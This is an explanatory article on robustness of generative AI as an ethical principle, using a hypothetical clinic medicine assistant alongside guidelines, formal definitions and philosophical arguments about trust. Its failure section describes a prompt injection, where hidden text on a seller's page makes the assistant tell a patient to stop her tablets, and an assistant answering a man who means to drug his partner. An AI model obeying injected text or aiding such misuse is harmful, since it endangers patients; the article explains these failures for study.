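# Robustness of generative AI as an ethical principle

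## Generative models and the principle that they should be robust

Robustness is one of the principles that ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) set for people who build and run AI systems. Roughly speaking, a robust system keeps working acceptably when conditions change and when people try to break or misuse it. Most early guidelines were written with decision-making systems in mind, such as programs that score loan applications. A generative model instead produces new text, images, sound, code or actions in response to an input. People use a single model for thousands of purposes, many of which its makers never thought of, so it is much less obvious what "working acceptably" means.

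In a hypothetical case, a clinic puts an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The clinic pays an AI company for access to a language model the company trained, then adds written instructions, its own patient leaflets and a web search tool. The company is the developer (whoever trains the model), and the clinic is the deployer (whoever builds the model into a product or service that people use).

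### How the assistant produces an answer

The developer starts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network a very large amount of text. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the network predicts text very well.

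The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that generative models learn from data instead of hand-written instructions and that their inner workings remain poorly understood. Nobody writes a rule about ibuprofen, for example, and the developer cannot look inside the model and read what it has learned about the drug.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, so it might follow a patient's question with three more questions, as many web pages do. Post-training teaches it to answer instead. The developer trains the network on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on preferences. People or other models compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers also use this stage to train the model to decline some requests. Even after post-training, models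 tend to guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

The finished model still outputs only probabilities for the next token. To write an answer, the system picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. This process, called sampling, brings chance into every reply. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, they got three different dates, all wrong. A deployer can have the system take the most probable token every time, which removes most of the variation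 but leaves the errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that language models commonly give every string of text some positive probability, so sampling from such a model always carries some chance of a falsehood. That chance may be tiny for a given question, but a run of good answers does not prove that it is zero.

Newer "reasoning" systems use the same loop to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Image generators typically start from random noise and refine it, so their output also depends partly on chance.

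Patients use the model together with everything that the developer and the clinic have put around it. The system places the clinic's instructions, and any leaflet passages or web pages that its search tool retrieves, before each question, and the model processes all of this text as one sequence of tokens. Filters may check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the patient. The clinic may require a login, and someone may review the logs. A safeguard is any training, filter, access rule or monitoring meant to prevent harmful outputs or uses. Layers of safeguards make a system more robust than any one of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps.

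If the clinic also connects the assistant to its prescription software, the assistant becomes an agent, which is a generative model connected to tools so that its outputs take effect in the world. A bad output may then send the pharmacy a repeat prescription for the wrong drug.

### Why there is no answer key

A classifier sorts inputs into categories fixed in advance. A bank might use one to predict whether a borrower will default. The classifier has two possible outputs, and the bank can test it on ten thousand past borrowers and count the mistakes. People will argue about whether those cases are representative and which mistakes cost more, but the bank knows the correct output for each case.

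No such list is possible for the clinic's assistant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 100 possible answers of 100 tokens, or about 1 followed by 470 zeros. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a huge number would be good answers to a question about ibuprofen, a huge number would be fluent and wrong, and some would be right except for a missing warning. The questions the assistant receives can vary just as widely.

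Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical version of the claim that generating is harder than classifying. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then set up a yes/no test, "is it valid?", in which half the examples are valid training texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. For a model straight out of pretraining on error-free text, they prove that

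err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is its error rate on the yes/no test, and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are, which they argue is small after pretraining. The fraction |V|/|E| is small whenever wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When both are small, the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on the yes/no test.

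Intuitively, a generator must implicitly evaluate every candidate answer, whereas a classifier evaluates only one. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Rarely mentioned drug interactions may be similar, although pharmacology has regularities that birthdays lack. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, so the result does not imply that every model must err, but such a model would be useless in a clinic.

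The theorem assumes that the line between V and E is given, but drawing that line is a large part of the clinic's difficulty. The right dose for an adult is wrong for a child, and one pharmacist will accept an answer that another would reject for not mentioning kidney disease. In practice, the clinic can only try a sample of questions and have someone competent judge the replies, and patients will ask questions outside that sample.

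### Three failures at the clinic

Patients on warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting, should not normally take ibuprofen because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The clinic's assistant gives this advice when a patient asks about the two drugs by name. Then someone types: "nan's been on the thinners since her funny turn, her back is killing her, two Nurofen yeah?" The model fails to connect "thinners" with warfarin and gives the usual adult dose of Nurofen, a brand of ibuprofen. Nobody intended this error. The wording differed from most of the model's training data and from everything the clinic had tested. A distribution shift is a difference like this one between the inputs or situations that occur in use and those covered in training or testing.

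Another patient asks whether a herbal supplement is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. The search tool returns a page from a company that sells the supplement. In white text on a white background, the company has added an instruction for AI systems to tell the reader that this product replaces prescription tablets. The patient can't see the instruction, but the model reads it like any other text and tells her she can stop taking her tablets. This is prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in material that a model reads so that the model follows it instead of its user. It is one kind of adversarial input, an input designed to cause a failure. The seller has no connection to the patient or the clinic and needs no access to the clinic's systems.

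In the last case, a man writes that he looks after his partner and asks which of her tablets would put her into a deep sleep, and how to hide the taste. He means to drug her. The assistant gives him the same accurate answer it would give a carer. This is misuse, meaning use of a system by a person who intends harm or who knowingly goes beyond its permitted uses. The clinic can't simply block the subject, because people who care for relatives with dementia ask about hiding tablets in food for decent reasons. Turning them away would be over-refusal, the blocking of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

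These cases differ in who, if anyone, wants the system to go wrong. Nobody does under a distribution shift, but an attacker does, and will probably try again if the first attempt fails. In misuse, the user wants the system to work well, and the harm comes from it doing so. The remedies differ accordingly. Training and testing on a wider range of phrasings would help nan. It would do much less against a seller who can keep rewriting the page until an attack works, and a more knowledgeable assistant is, if anything, more useful to the man with the tablets.

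The categories overlap. If the assistant refuses the man and he then looks for wording that gets past the refusal, he is using an adversarial input for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society at large. The supplement page has elements of the first two, because someone maliciously caused what is, from the patient's perspective, a malfunction.

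### Where the principle comes from

The best-known wordings of the principle come from two documents from the spring of 2019. One is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which its High-Level Expert Group on AI presented that April after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it made "technical robustness and safety" one of seven requirements.

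PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety* reproduces the central passage in a guide to data-protection law. The passage describes technical robustness as "closely linked to the principle of prevention of harm". Developers should take a preventive approach to risk, so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm". Systems should also meet this standard if their operating environment changes, or if other agents, human or artificial, interact with them adversarially. Nan's question and the supplement page fit that description quite well.

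Under this text, developers need only minimise unexpected harm but must prevent unacceptable harm, and it does not specify which harms fall into each category. It also lists four components of robustness: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Reproducibility is an awkward requirement for a system that samples its answers. The clinic could reasonably hope for the same advice each time, even if the wording varies.

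The other document is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted in May 2019. Under its Principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe from design to retirement. They should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, both in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The Recommendation is not legally binding, though 47 jurisdictions had endorsed its principles by 2024.

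The 2019 text of the OECD Recommendation defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which does not quite describe generated text such as a paragraph of advice about tablets. In November 2023 the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, and in May 2024 it revised the principles themselves. Principle 1.4 now covers security risks as well as safety risks. It also calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, and for mechanisms to bolster "information integrity" where technically feasible. The OECD also added a clause to the principle on human rights and democratic values, covering uses outside the intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not.

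In *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. It suggests risk management to protect against foreseeable misuse and the risks of using a system for purposes it wasn't designed for. That advice suits the clinic better than the developer, because the clinic's assistant has a purpose and a sensible person could foresee many misuses of it. The underlying model was designed for no particular purpose, so for almost any use, it is hard to say whether it falls within the original design.

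It is not fully settled whether robustness is an *ethical* principle. The expert group listed "robust" next to "ethical", as if they were separate qualities, but also tied robustness to the prevention of harm. The OECD avoided the word "ethical". According to *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's website about the 2024 update, the organisation preferred specific terms such as fairness and transparency because ethics depends on values that vary between cultures.

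Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2025), in *Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI*, do count robustness among the ethical principles, and they argue that generative models have made its ethical side more apparent. Their paper is a scoping review, a survey meant to map what a literature contains. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for English-language work on ethics and generative AI or large language models from before April 2024, and kept only articles that set out a list of ethical principles or issues. That left 27. They matched the entries on these lists against eleven principles that an influential 2019 review of AI guidelines had found, and sorted whatever did not fit into six new ones:

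- respect for intellectual property
- truthfulness
- robustness
- recognition of malicious uses
- sociocultural responsibility
- human-centric design

Laine and colleagues use "new" in a modest sense, to mean issues that arise more prominently with generative AI than with earlier systems. Of the six, they single out intellectual property, truthfulness and human-centric design as the real additions to the debate, but not robustness. Their table shows that six of the 27 articles list robustness as such, and Laine and colleagues file looser items such as "recency", "novelty" and "anticipation" under the same heading. The review is decent evidence that writers on generative AI keep returning to robustness, but it can't show how much robustness matters compared with the other sixteen principles, which was not its aim.

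By their definition, a robust system should "consistently deliver high performance across various scenarios" and deal efficiently with exceptions, anomalies and unexpected inputs. They associate a lack of robustness with risks including critical system failures, leaks of confidential data, and prompt injection. So the odd phrasing about nan and the seller's hidden instruction both count as failures of robustness.

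Laine and colleagues use truthfulness to cover inaccuracies that no malicious user has caused. The wrong dose of ibuprofen seems to fit there too, and they mention made-up information under both truthfulness and robustness. The man with the tablets falls under recognition of malicious uses, which they admit is close to the older principle of non-maleficence (do no harm). Yet they define recognition of malicious uses as a demand for "robust safeguards against potential misuse". If the man tries five wordings and the fifth gets past the refusal, the clinic has a misuse problem because its safeguard was not robust.

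## What it means for a system to be robust

The clinic's assistant can lack robustness in seemingly unrelated ways. Its advice on ibuprofen changes when a patient uses slang, and it grants a request it had refused after a man rewords it. Researchers also use the word loosely. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion is ill-defined. They report a general definition, that a model's performance should be insensitive to "miscalculations of its parameters", but the two main branches of research they identify both concern changes to the input. "Performance" meant accuracy in some papers and running time in others. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but, according to Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) in *Lost in Vagueness*, leaves the definition underspecified.

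### A definition with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a definition meant to cover all these uses. They treat robustness as a relation, in which one thing stays stable while another changes. The thing that must stay stable is the target, for example the share of the assistant's answers that a pharmacist would accept. The thing that changes is the modifier, for example how patients word their questions. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

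for all m in D_M: d_T(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α_T

T is the target, M is the modifier, and D_M is the domain, a set of values that M can take. T | do(M) = m is the target after someone sets the modifier to m. d_T measures the distance between two values of the target, and α_T is the tolerance, which is zero or greater. Because the condition must hold for all m in the domain, a system that violates it for even one value is not robust.

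The "do" comes from the study of causation and distinguishes changing something from observing it. If the clinic compared the misspelt questions in its logs with the correctly spelt ones, it might find worse answers to the misspelt ones because people in a hurry ask about more urgent problems. To isolate the effect of spelling, it has to take one set of questions and misspell them. Freiesleben and Grote add that nobody needs to carry out every such change, since the target is robust if it *would* stay stable under them.

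In a hypothetical example, pharmacists accept 95% of the assistant's answers to a set of ordinary questions. The clinic then rewrites the questions in three ways and has the new answers judged, with a tolerance of two percentage points.

| Wording | Acceptable answers | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 95% | – |
| Formal | 94.5% | 0.5 points |
| Misspelt | 94% | 1 point |
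| Machine-translated | 88% | 7 points |

The assistant is robust if the domain contains only formal and misspelt wording, because the largest distance is then one point, but it is not robust if the domain also includes machine-translated questions. The assistant is the same in both cases, so a claim that a system is robust means little without a stated domain.

Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user, who should ask which changes might occur and which worst case needs a guarantee. The clinic can't include every change, because, as they point out, mathematical results called the "no free lunch" theorems imply that every model's performance drops under some conditions. It should include machine translation if many of its patients write through a translation program, and could reasonably leave it out if none do. The tolerance also depends on the setting. Freiesleben and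 Grote would allow much less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The distance function also needs some thought, because the formula measures stability and so counts changes in either direction. If formal wording had *raised* the share of acceptable answers to 99%, the target would have moved by four points, and the assistant would have failed the test even though it had improved. The clinic would probably prefer to count only falls.

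Another survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), defines robustness as maintaining performance and intended behaviour when inputs or contexts vary, and it counts accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness as parts of that behaviour. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms these are four targets, and a system can be robust in one but not in another. Misspellings might not affect the assistant's dosing advice but still weaken its refusals.

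### Accuracy, generalisation and uncertainty

Robustness measures a system's performance against its own baseline, so an assistant that gives acceptable answers 40% of the time, however patients word their questions, is perfectly robust by the formula. Robustness therefore differs from accuracy, which is how well a system's answers match the right ones, and from reliability, which is how often the system does what it should under its intended conditions.

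Generalisation, in its standard sense, means doing well on new examples drawn from the same source as the training data. A model that has memorised its training examples fails at this. Freiesleben and Grote argue that generalisation can't replace robustness because it assumes conditions stay the same, while robustness concerns what happens when they change. They also call generalisation a necessary condition for robustness, which doesn't follow from their formula, as the 40% assistant shows. The claim makes more sense as advice about when to ask whether a model is robust, since they write that if a model doesn't generalise, "robustness is the least of its problems".

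Some researchers use "generalisation" more broadly, to mean good performance on data from a *different* source. This is much closer to robustness, but Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons for keeping the terms apart. First, nobody has fixed which other sources count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Second, generalisation covers only performance, while the target of robustness can also be a single prediction or an explanation of one. Third, robustness is a causal notion, so it can guide people improving a model as well as those auditing it. The first reason is not very strong, since one could specify the sources and the acceptable drop, and the result would be the same as robustness of performance. But the confusion they describe has persisted. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Buhmann and colleagues (2025) complain that most evaluations still equate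 robustness with generalisation and measure it with accuracy scores, which were not designed for the purpose.

Extrapolation means making predictions beyond the range of the training data. If the assistant was trained on questions about doses up to 800 mg and a patient asks about 2,000 mg, it has to extrapolate. The question is unusual, but the relationship between questions and correct answers stays the same. That relationship can also change, as in Freiesleben and Grote's example of a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs in 2020, but they had become less common by the end of 2022 because the virus had mutated. The same symptoms then called for a different prediction. Unlike extrapolation, robustness covers changes of this kind, so Freiesleben and Grote regard extrapolation as at most a special case of robustness.

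Uncertainty estimation is the concept closest to robustness, because it also measures how a target responds when conditions vary, but it weights conditions by how likely they are. Suppose that one question in twenty reaches the clinic through a translation program, and that the assistant answers 88% of these acceptably and 95% of the rest. The expected share of acceptable answers is then 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 88% = 94.65%, only about a third of a point below the baseline. But patients who depend on translation always face the 88% rate. A robustness test treats every condition in the domain equally, so the seven-point drop counts in full however rare translated questions are.

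Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness and uncertainty estimates complementary. They recommend using uncertainty estimates to decide whether to trust an individual prediction, and robustness to judge a model as a whole, partly because no one can sensibly assign probabilities to every future condition.

### What should stay the same when many answers are acceptable

Robustness is easy to define for a classifier, because the label either changes or it doesn't. An AI assistant can word good advice in many ways, and because it samples its answers, it may produce different text even when asked an identical question. Its robustness therefore can't be defined as giving the same wording each time.

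One alternative is sameness of meaning. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes a score for this. The tester writes several equivalent versions of each question and compares every pair of outputs. A pair counts as consistent if the distance in meaning between the two outputs is below a set threshold, and the score is the share of consistent pairs, averaged over all questions. If the clinic asks about warfarin and ibuprofen in three ways, and two answers advise against the combination while the third allows it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the score for that question is one third. If all three answers wrongly allowed the combination, the score would be 1, because it measures only consistency.

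The clinic could instead require only that each answer be acceptable, as in the worked example. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related contrast between two measures. The first is one minus the worst risk that any permitted attack can cause. The second measures how little the model's output probabilities shift when the input changes slightly. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second if small edits made it switch between equally good answers, but this switching would not harm patients.

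All of these measures depend on knowing which edits leave the meaning of a question unchanged, which is hard to judge. Automated tests often rely on similarity scores, which compare numerical summaries of two sentences. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions. They then used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only the rewordings that both implied the original and were implied by it. A second model refined the selection, and a clinical expert audited it.

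Alkaeed and colleagues used the questions that passed their filter to test 16 open-source models. Medical training did not consistently make models more stable. Changes in a model's stated confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, which is a practical reason not to use confidence as a stand-in for robustness. The filter is a clear improvement on similarity scores, but it is strict. It would probably reject the wording about nan, because other drugs also reduce clotting and a question about "thinners" therefore does not imply one about warfarin. The assistant should still warn against ibuprofen in both cases.

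Sometimes a small edit *should* change the output. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave 50 programming problems to six leading models of the time and altered the problem text in steps. In one series they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", so that the old solution was no longer correct. Only 54% of the resulting programs departed from the old solution. The true share of proper responses may have been even lower, because any program that failed the original tests counted as a departure, including one with an ordinary bug. But the function's name still described the old problem, and a human programmer might also have trusted it over one odd word. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, about two thirds of the programs departed. Today's models are several generations newer, so these figures are a poor guide to their performance.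 Still, a test that rewarded only unchanged output would have counted the missed edits as successes.

Freiesleben and Grote mention a similar case from image recognition. Some methods for explaining a model's decision highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. Researchers found that these highlights were robust to changes in the model itself, which is a flaw in a method meant to explain the model.

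A sensible test therefore contains both kinds of edit. *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating answers to questions about natural hazards, first paraphrases a question, which should not change the answer's meaning, and then changes the hazard or the location, which should. The clinic could do the same by rewording a question about an adult's dose and then changing the adult to a child.

Acceptability seems the best target for the clinic because it handles both cases. When the question is about a child instead of an adult, the advice has to change for the share of acceptable answers to stay the same. But acceptability takes more work to measure, because a competent person has to judge whether each answer is acceptable for its question, while a program can compare the meaning of two answers instantly.

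### Why a trustworthy answer cannot be robust everywhere

As a dose increases, the correct answer to "Is this dose safe?" changes at some point from yes to no. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, uses logic to show that such boundaries create problems for almost any strict notion of robustness.

The simplest version of the argument proceeds through a chain of similar questions. Suppose patients ask a clinic's AI assistant whether they may take a certain amount of ibuprofen in a day, and the clinic's rule is to stay under 1,200 mg. The assistant answers yes for 400 mg and no for 4,000 mg. Two questions are relevantly similar if their doses differ by 1 mg or less. The clinic decides to trust a yes only if yes is a robust answer, meaning that whenever the assistant answers yes to a question, it also answers yes to every relevantly similar one.

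1. The assistant answers yes for 400 mg.
2. The question about 401 mg is relevantly similar, so the assistant must answer yes to that as well.
3. The same requirement now applies at 401 mg, so the assistant must answer yes for 402 mg.
4. After 3,600 such steps, the assistant must answer yes for 4,000 mg. But it answers no.

Only an assistant that answers yes to every dose or to none meets the requirement. An assistant that follows the clinic's rule perfectly breaks the requirement between 1,199 and 1,200 mg, where its answer should change.

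Hornischer proves this for any set of inputs in which small steps connect any input to any other. The result still holds with smaller steps, since they only make the chain longer. The philosopher Timothy Williamson makes a similar argument about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If feeling cold always came with the ability to know it, and such knowledge required that the person still feel cold a millisecond later, then they would still feel cold at noon.

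Hornischer's main theorem does without the chain. It rests on four principles, each of which looks reasonable by itself:

- Factivity: if a system shows a behaviour robustly, then it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: if a behaviour is trustworthy, the system shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, then there is an input on which it is *robustly* absent. If the assistant ever withholds a yes, there should be some dose, such as 4,000 mg, at which it withholds a yes for all the neighbouring doses too.
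- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the fact that nobody can easily trick the system into it. On every input, the system either shows the behaviour already or robustly does not. (The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who studied sentences like "it is raining, but I don't believe it".)

The theorem states that these principles together make every trustworthy behaviour trivial. If the system shows the behaviour on one input similar to a given input, it shows that behaviour on all such inputs, so there are no borderline cases.

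To see why, suppose there is a borderline question, which the assistant does not answer yes to although it answers yes to a similar one. We call such a question trickable. By Moore-closure, "not trickable" is a trustworthy behaviour, and it is absent on this question. By Countermodels, some question Q must then be robustly trickable, meaning that Q and every question similar to it are trickable. By definition, none of these questions gets a yes. But Factivity makes Q itself trickable, so some question similar to Q does get a yes. This contradiction shows that borderline questions can't exist. The rest follows from the Robustness principle, which extends any yes to all similar questions.

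Hornischer adapted this proof from Fitch's paradox, which is an argument that if every truth *could* be known, then every truth is already known. If p is true and nobody knows it, then "p is true and nobody knows it" is also a truth, but nobody could ever know it, because anyone who did would know p. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) explains that the same reasoning applies to any operator that implies truth and distributes over "and". "Robustly" has both properties if it means "on all relevantly similar inputs".

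The difficulty the theorem identifies comes from the strict requirement rather than from neural networks, since the chain argument also applies to a one-line program that compares a dose with 1,200. The theorem doesn't show how often real models fail, or that stickers or slang will inevitably fool them. It also doesn't undermine Freiesleben and Grote's definition, because the chain argument depends on resetting the baseline at every step, while the clinic in the worked example measures every change from one fixed baseline and doesn't have to reset it.

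### Ways out

Hornischer examines three ways of making "robust" precise. The uniform version uses the same margin everywhere, like the 1 mg in the dose example. It satisfies all four principles, so it rules out nontrivial behaviour unless the inputs fall into well-separated groups. If patients only ever asked about 400 mg and 4,000 mg, no chain would connect the two questions, and the assistant could robustly answer yes to one and no to the other. Real questions are rarely so well separated, and Hornischer concludes that uniform robustness is too strong.

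Engineers have found a practical way to keep a fixed margin. Before Hornischer's theorem, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) had noted that a classifier can't be stable at every point unless it is degenerate, and proposed an extra output meaning "cannot certify". Under the resulting requirement, as stated in *Beyond Robustness* (2021), any two sufficiently close inputs must get the same answer, or the classifier must flag at least one of them as too near the boundary. The assistant might answer yes up to 1,100 mg, no from 1,300 mg, and "ask the pharmacist" in between. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the answer still switches from yes to "ask the pharmacist" at some dose, but a clinic can accept that switch more easily than one from yes to no. If the band is too wide, though, the assistant refers people to the pharmacist with questions it could have answered.

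The non-uniform version lets the margin shrink near the boundary. An assistant that answers yes to every dose under 1,200 mg has a margin of 200 mg at 1,000 mg and 1 mg at 1,199 mg. Every yes has *some* margin, so the answer is robust without being trivial. This version does not satisfy Countermodels, because if doses vary continuously, the only trickable dose is exactly 1,200 mg, and it isn't robustly trickable since the doses around it aren't trickable.

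Hornischer finds the non-uniform version too weak because almost any system satisfies it. A typical neural network computes a continuous function of its input, and a classifier built on it might give a positive answer whenever the function's value exceeds 0.9. Any input that gets a positive answer can then change by some amount without changing the answer, however the network was trained, but that amount may be far too small to matter. An image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for something else when someone adds a small sticker would still count as robust.

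Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, try to rescue it by changing what counts as a neighbour. They replace numerical distance between images with a structure based on human judgements about which cases are clear. A modeller might require robust recognition of clear stop signs but accept mistakes on signs in terrible weather. A classification can then be correct without being robust, as with a handwritten 5 that is nearly a 3. This also seems a more natural way to think about the dose example, since a pharmacist could mark the clear cases and leave the rest as borderline. However, much then depends on the judgement of whoever decides which cases are clear.

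Hornischer favours the third version, which is probabilistic, as a promising start rather than a finished account. A behaviour is robust on an input if a randomly chosen similar input would show it with a probability above some threshold, such as 70%, with closer inputs more likely to be chosen. A few similar inputs can now lack the behaviour, so the chain need not start. This version also gives up Countermodels, and it gives up full Factivity because a behaviour can hold for most similar inputs and fail on the actual one. It still has borderline cases. If the random choice is equally likely to raise or lower the dose, nearly half the inputs similar to 1,199 mg are over the limit, so the "yes" at that dose is not robust. Hornischer considers this an advantage because it means that not every classifier is robust, as it would be under the non-uniform version.

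The probabilistic version also suits systems that sample their answers. Hornischer imagines asking a language model for a fact about Paris and checking whether a large enough share of its possible answers mention the city. The clinic could check in the same way whether the assistant robustly warns about bleeding. But thresholds create a problem related to the lottery paradox, in which it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. Suppose that 80% of answers warn about bleeding and 80% tell the patient to ring the pharmacist. With a threshold of 70%, both behaviours are robust, but the share of answers that do both could be as low as 60%, which is below the threshold. A patient needs both pieces of advice in the same answer, so the clinic should apply its threshold to whole answers, not to their parts.

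## Being usually right and being dependable

A threshold such as 70% or 95% sets the share of failures the clinic accepts. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Pritchard (2026) argues that counting failures is not enough, because a source of information can be right nearly every time and still not deserve trust if it could easily have been wrong each time.

### The parachute that nearly fails

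Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens on 99% of jumps but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing every time someone pulls the cord. The parachute is reliable in a purely statistical sense. But Pritchard calls an outcome safe only if it could not easily have failed to occur, so this parachute's opening is not safe. The same is true of a car that usually starts in the morning, but only barely.

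Applied to generative AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To trust something is, at least, to rely on it for some outcome.
2. Reliance is appropriate only if the outcome is safe.
3. When someone trusts a source of information, the outcome they rely on is a true answer.
4. Generative AI could easily give false answers, although most of its answers are true.
5. So generative AI is not a trustworthy source of information.

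Pritchard also concludes that being almost certainly right isn't enough for knowledge. Suppose you believe that your lottery ticket has lost, only because the odds against it are so long. You are almost certainly right, but Pritchard denies that you know it, since you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You can come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers. If knowledge requires safety in this way, a patient whose only reason for believing some advice is that the clinic's assistant gave it doesn't know that the advice is right, even when it is.

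Most of the controversy is about premises 2 and 4. Pritchard supports premise 4 with the character of models' errors rather than with error rates. Models sometimes invent facts and sources, and they usually withdraw them as soon as a user objects. A confused expert would at least be trying to get the answer right, and a liar would probably stick to the lie, so Pritchard concludes that models are fundamentally unconcerned with truth. He calls this "epistemic indifference", following Johan Fredrikzon. Models give true answers by default because they imitate experts, but they also easily give false ones.

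He also points out that a model can describe one image correctly and fail completely on another that people can't distinguish from it. In the talk *Is AI Safe for Knowledge?*, Pedersen (2026) uses similar errors by image classifiers to argue that many true beliefs based on AI fail the safety condition. These errors are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem, because the images that cause them usually come from someone who has searched for the right pixels to change. Whether such a failure could easily happen depends a lot on whether anyone is trying to cause it.

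In the same paper, Pritchard separately argues that the kind of trust people place in each other requires an informant to believe what they tell you. He borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well without believing it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out. On his account, a model can't even be insincere, because it doesn't understand the language it produces and so has no beliefs about its content.

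Pritchard describes the premise about understanding as the general consensus, though he acknowledges some dissent in a footnote. The strange errors he cites show that models work differently from people, but a system could work differently and still understand some things. The parachute argument doesn't need this premise, since nobody expects a parachute to understand anything.

### How near a failure has to be

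The parachute example gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. A parachute with a 1% chance of failing on each jump has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 jumps, so a skydiver could reject it on probability alone. Pritchard notes that skydivers carry a reserve chute and explains this by safety, because with two chutes a fatal failure could not easily happen. But if each chute fails independently 1% of the time, the reserve also cuts the chance of a fatal failure to one in 10,000. The example therefore doesn't show whether the skydiver cares about safety or probability.

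A cleaner test would hold the probability fixed. Pritchard tried this in 2015 with a thought experiment about two bombs, which *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) discusses at length. The first bomb explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The second explodes if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of fourteen million to one against for each bomb, and judges the first far riskier because so little would have to change for it to go off. When Ebert and colleagues put the cases to 105 people, most judged the two risks equal, although people tended to prefer the second bomb. The result makes it harder to treat Pritchard's verdict as obvious, though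 a survey can't settle what risk is.

We also need a way to measure how "easily" something could happen. In a passage quoted in *Three conceptions of risk*, Pritchard measures how near an event is by how much the actual world would have to change for it to happen. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, object that a single nearby possibility is then enough to show that an event could easily happen. The odds against a uranium-238 atom decaying in the next year are billions to one, but because decay is spontaneous, a world in which the atom decays is extremely close to ours.

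A model that samples its answers is much like the atom, because a false answer is only a different random draw away. For practical purposes, nearness can't be all that counts, since an assistant that is wrong once in a billion replies would then be as unsafe as one that is wrong once in ten. Hirvelä and Paterson propose that risk depends both on how close the failures are and on the proportion of possible worlds in which they occur. This distinguishes the two assistants, but it does so by reintroducing something like frequency.

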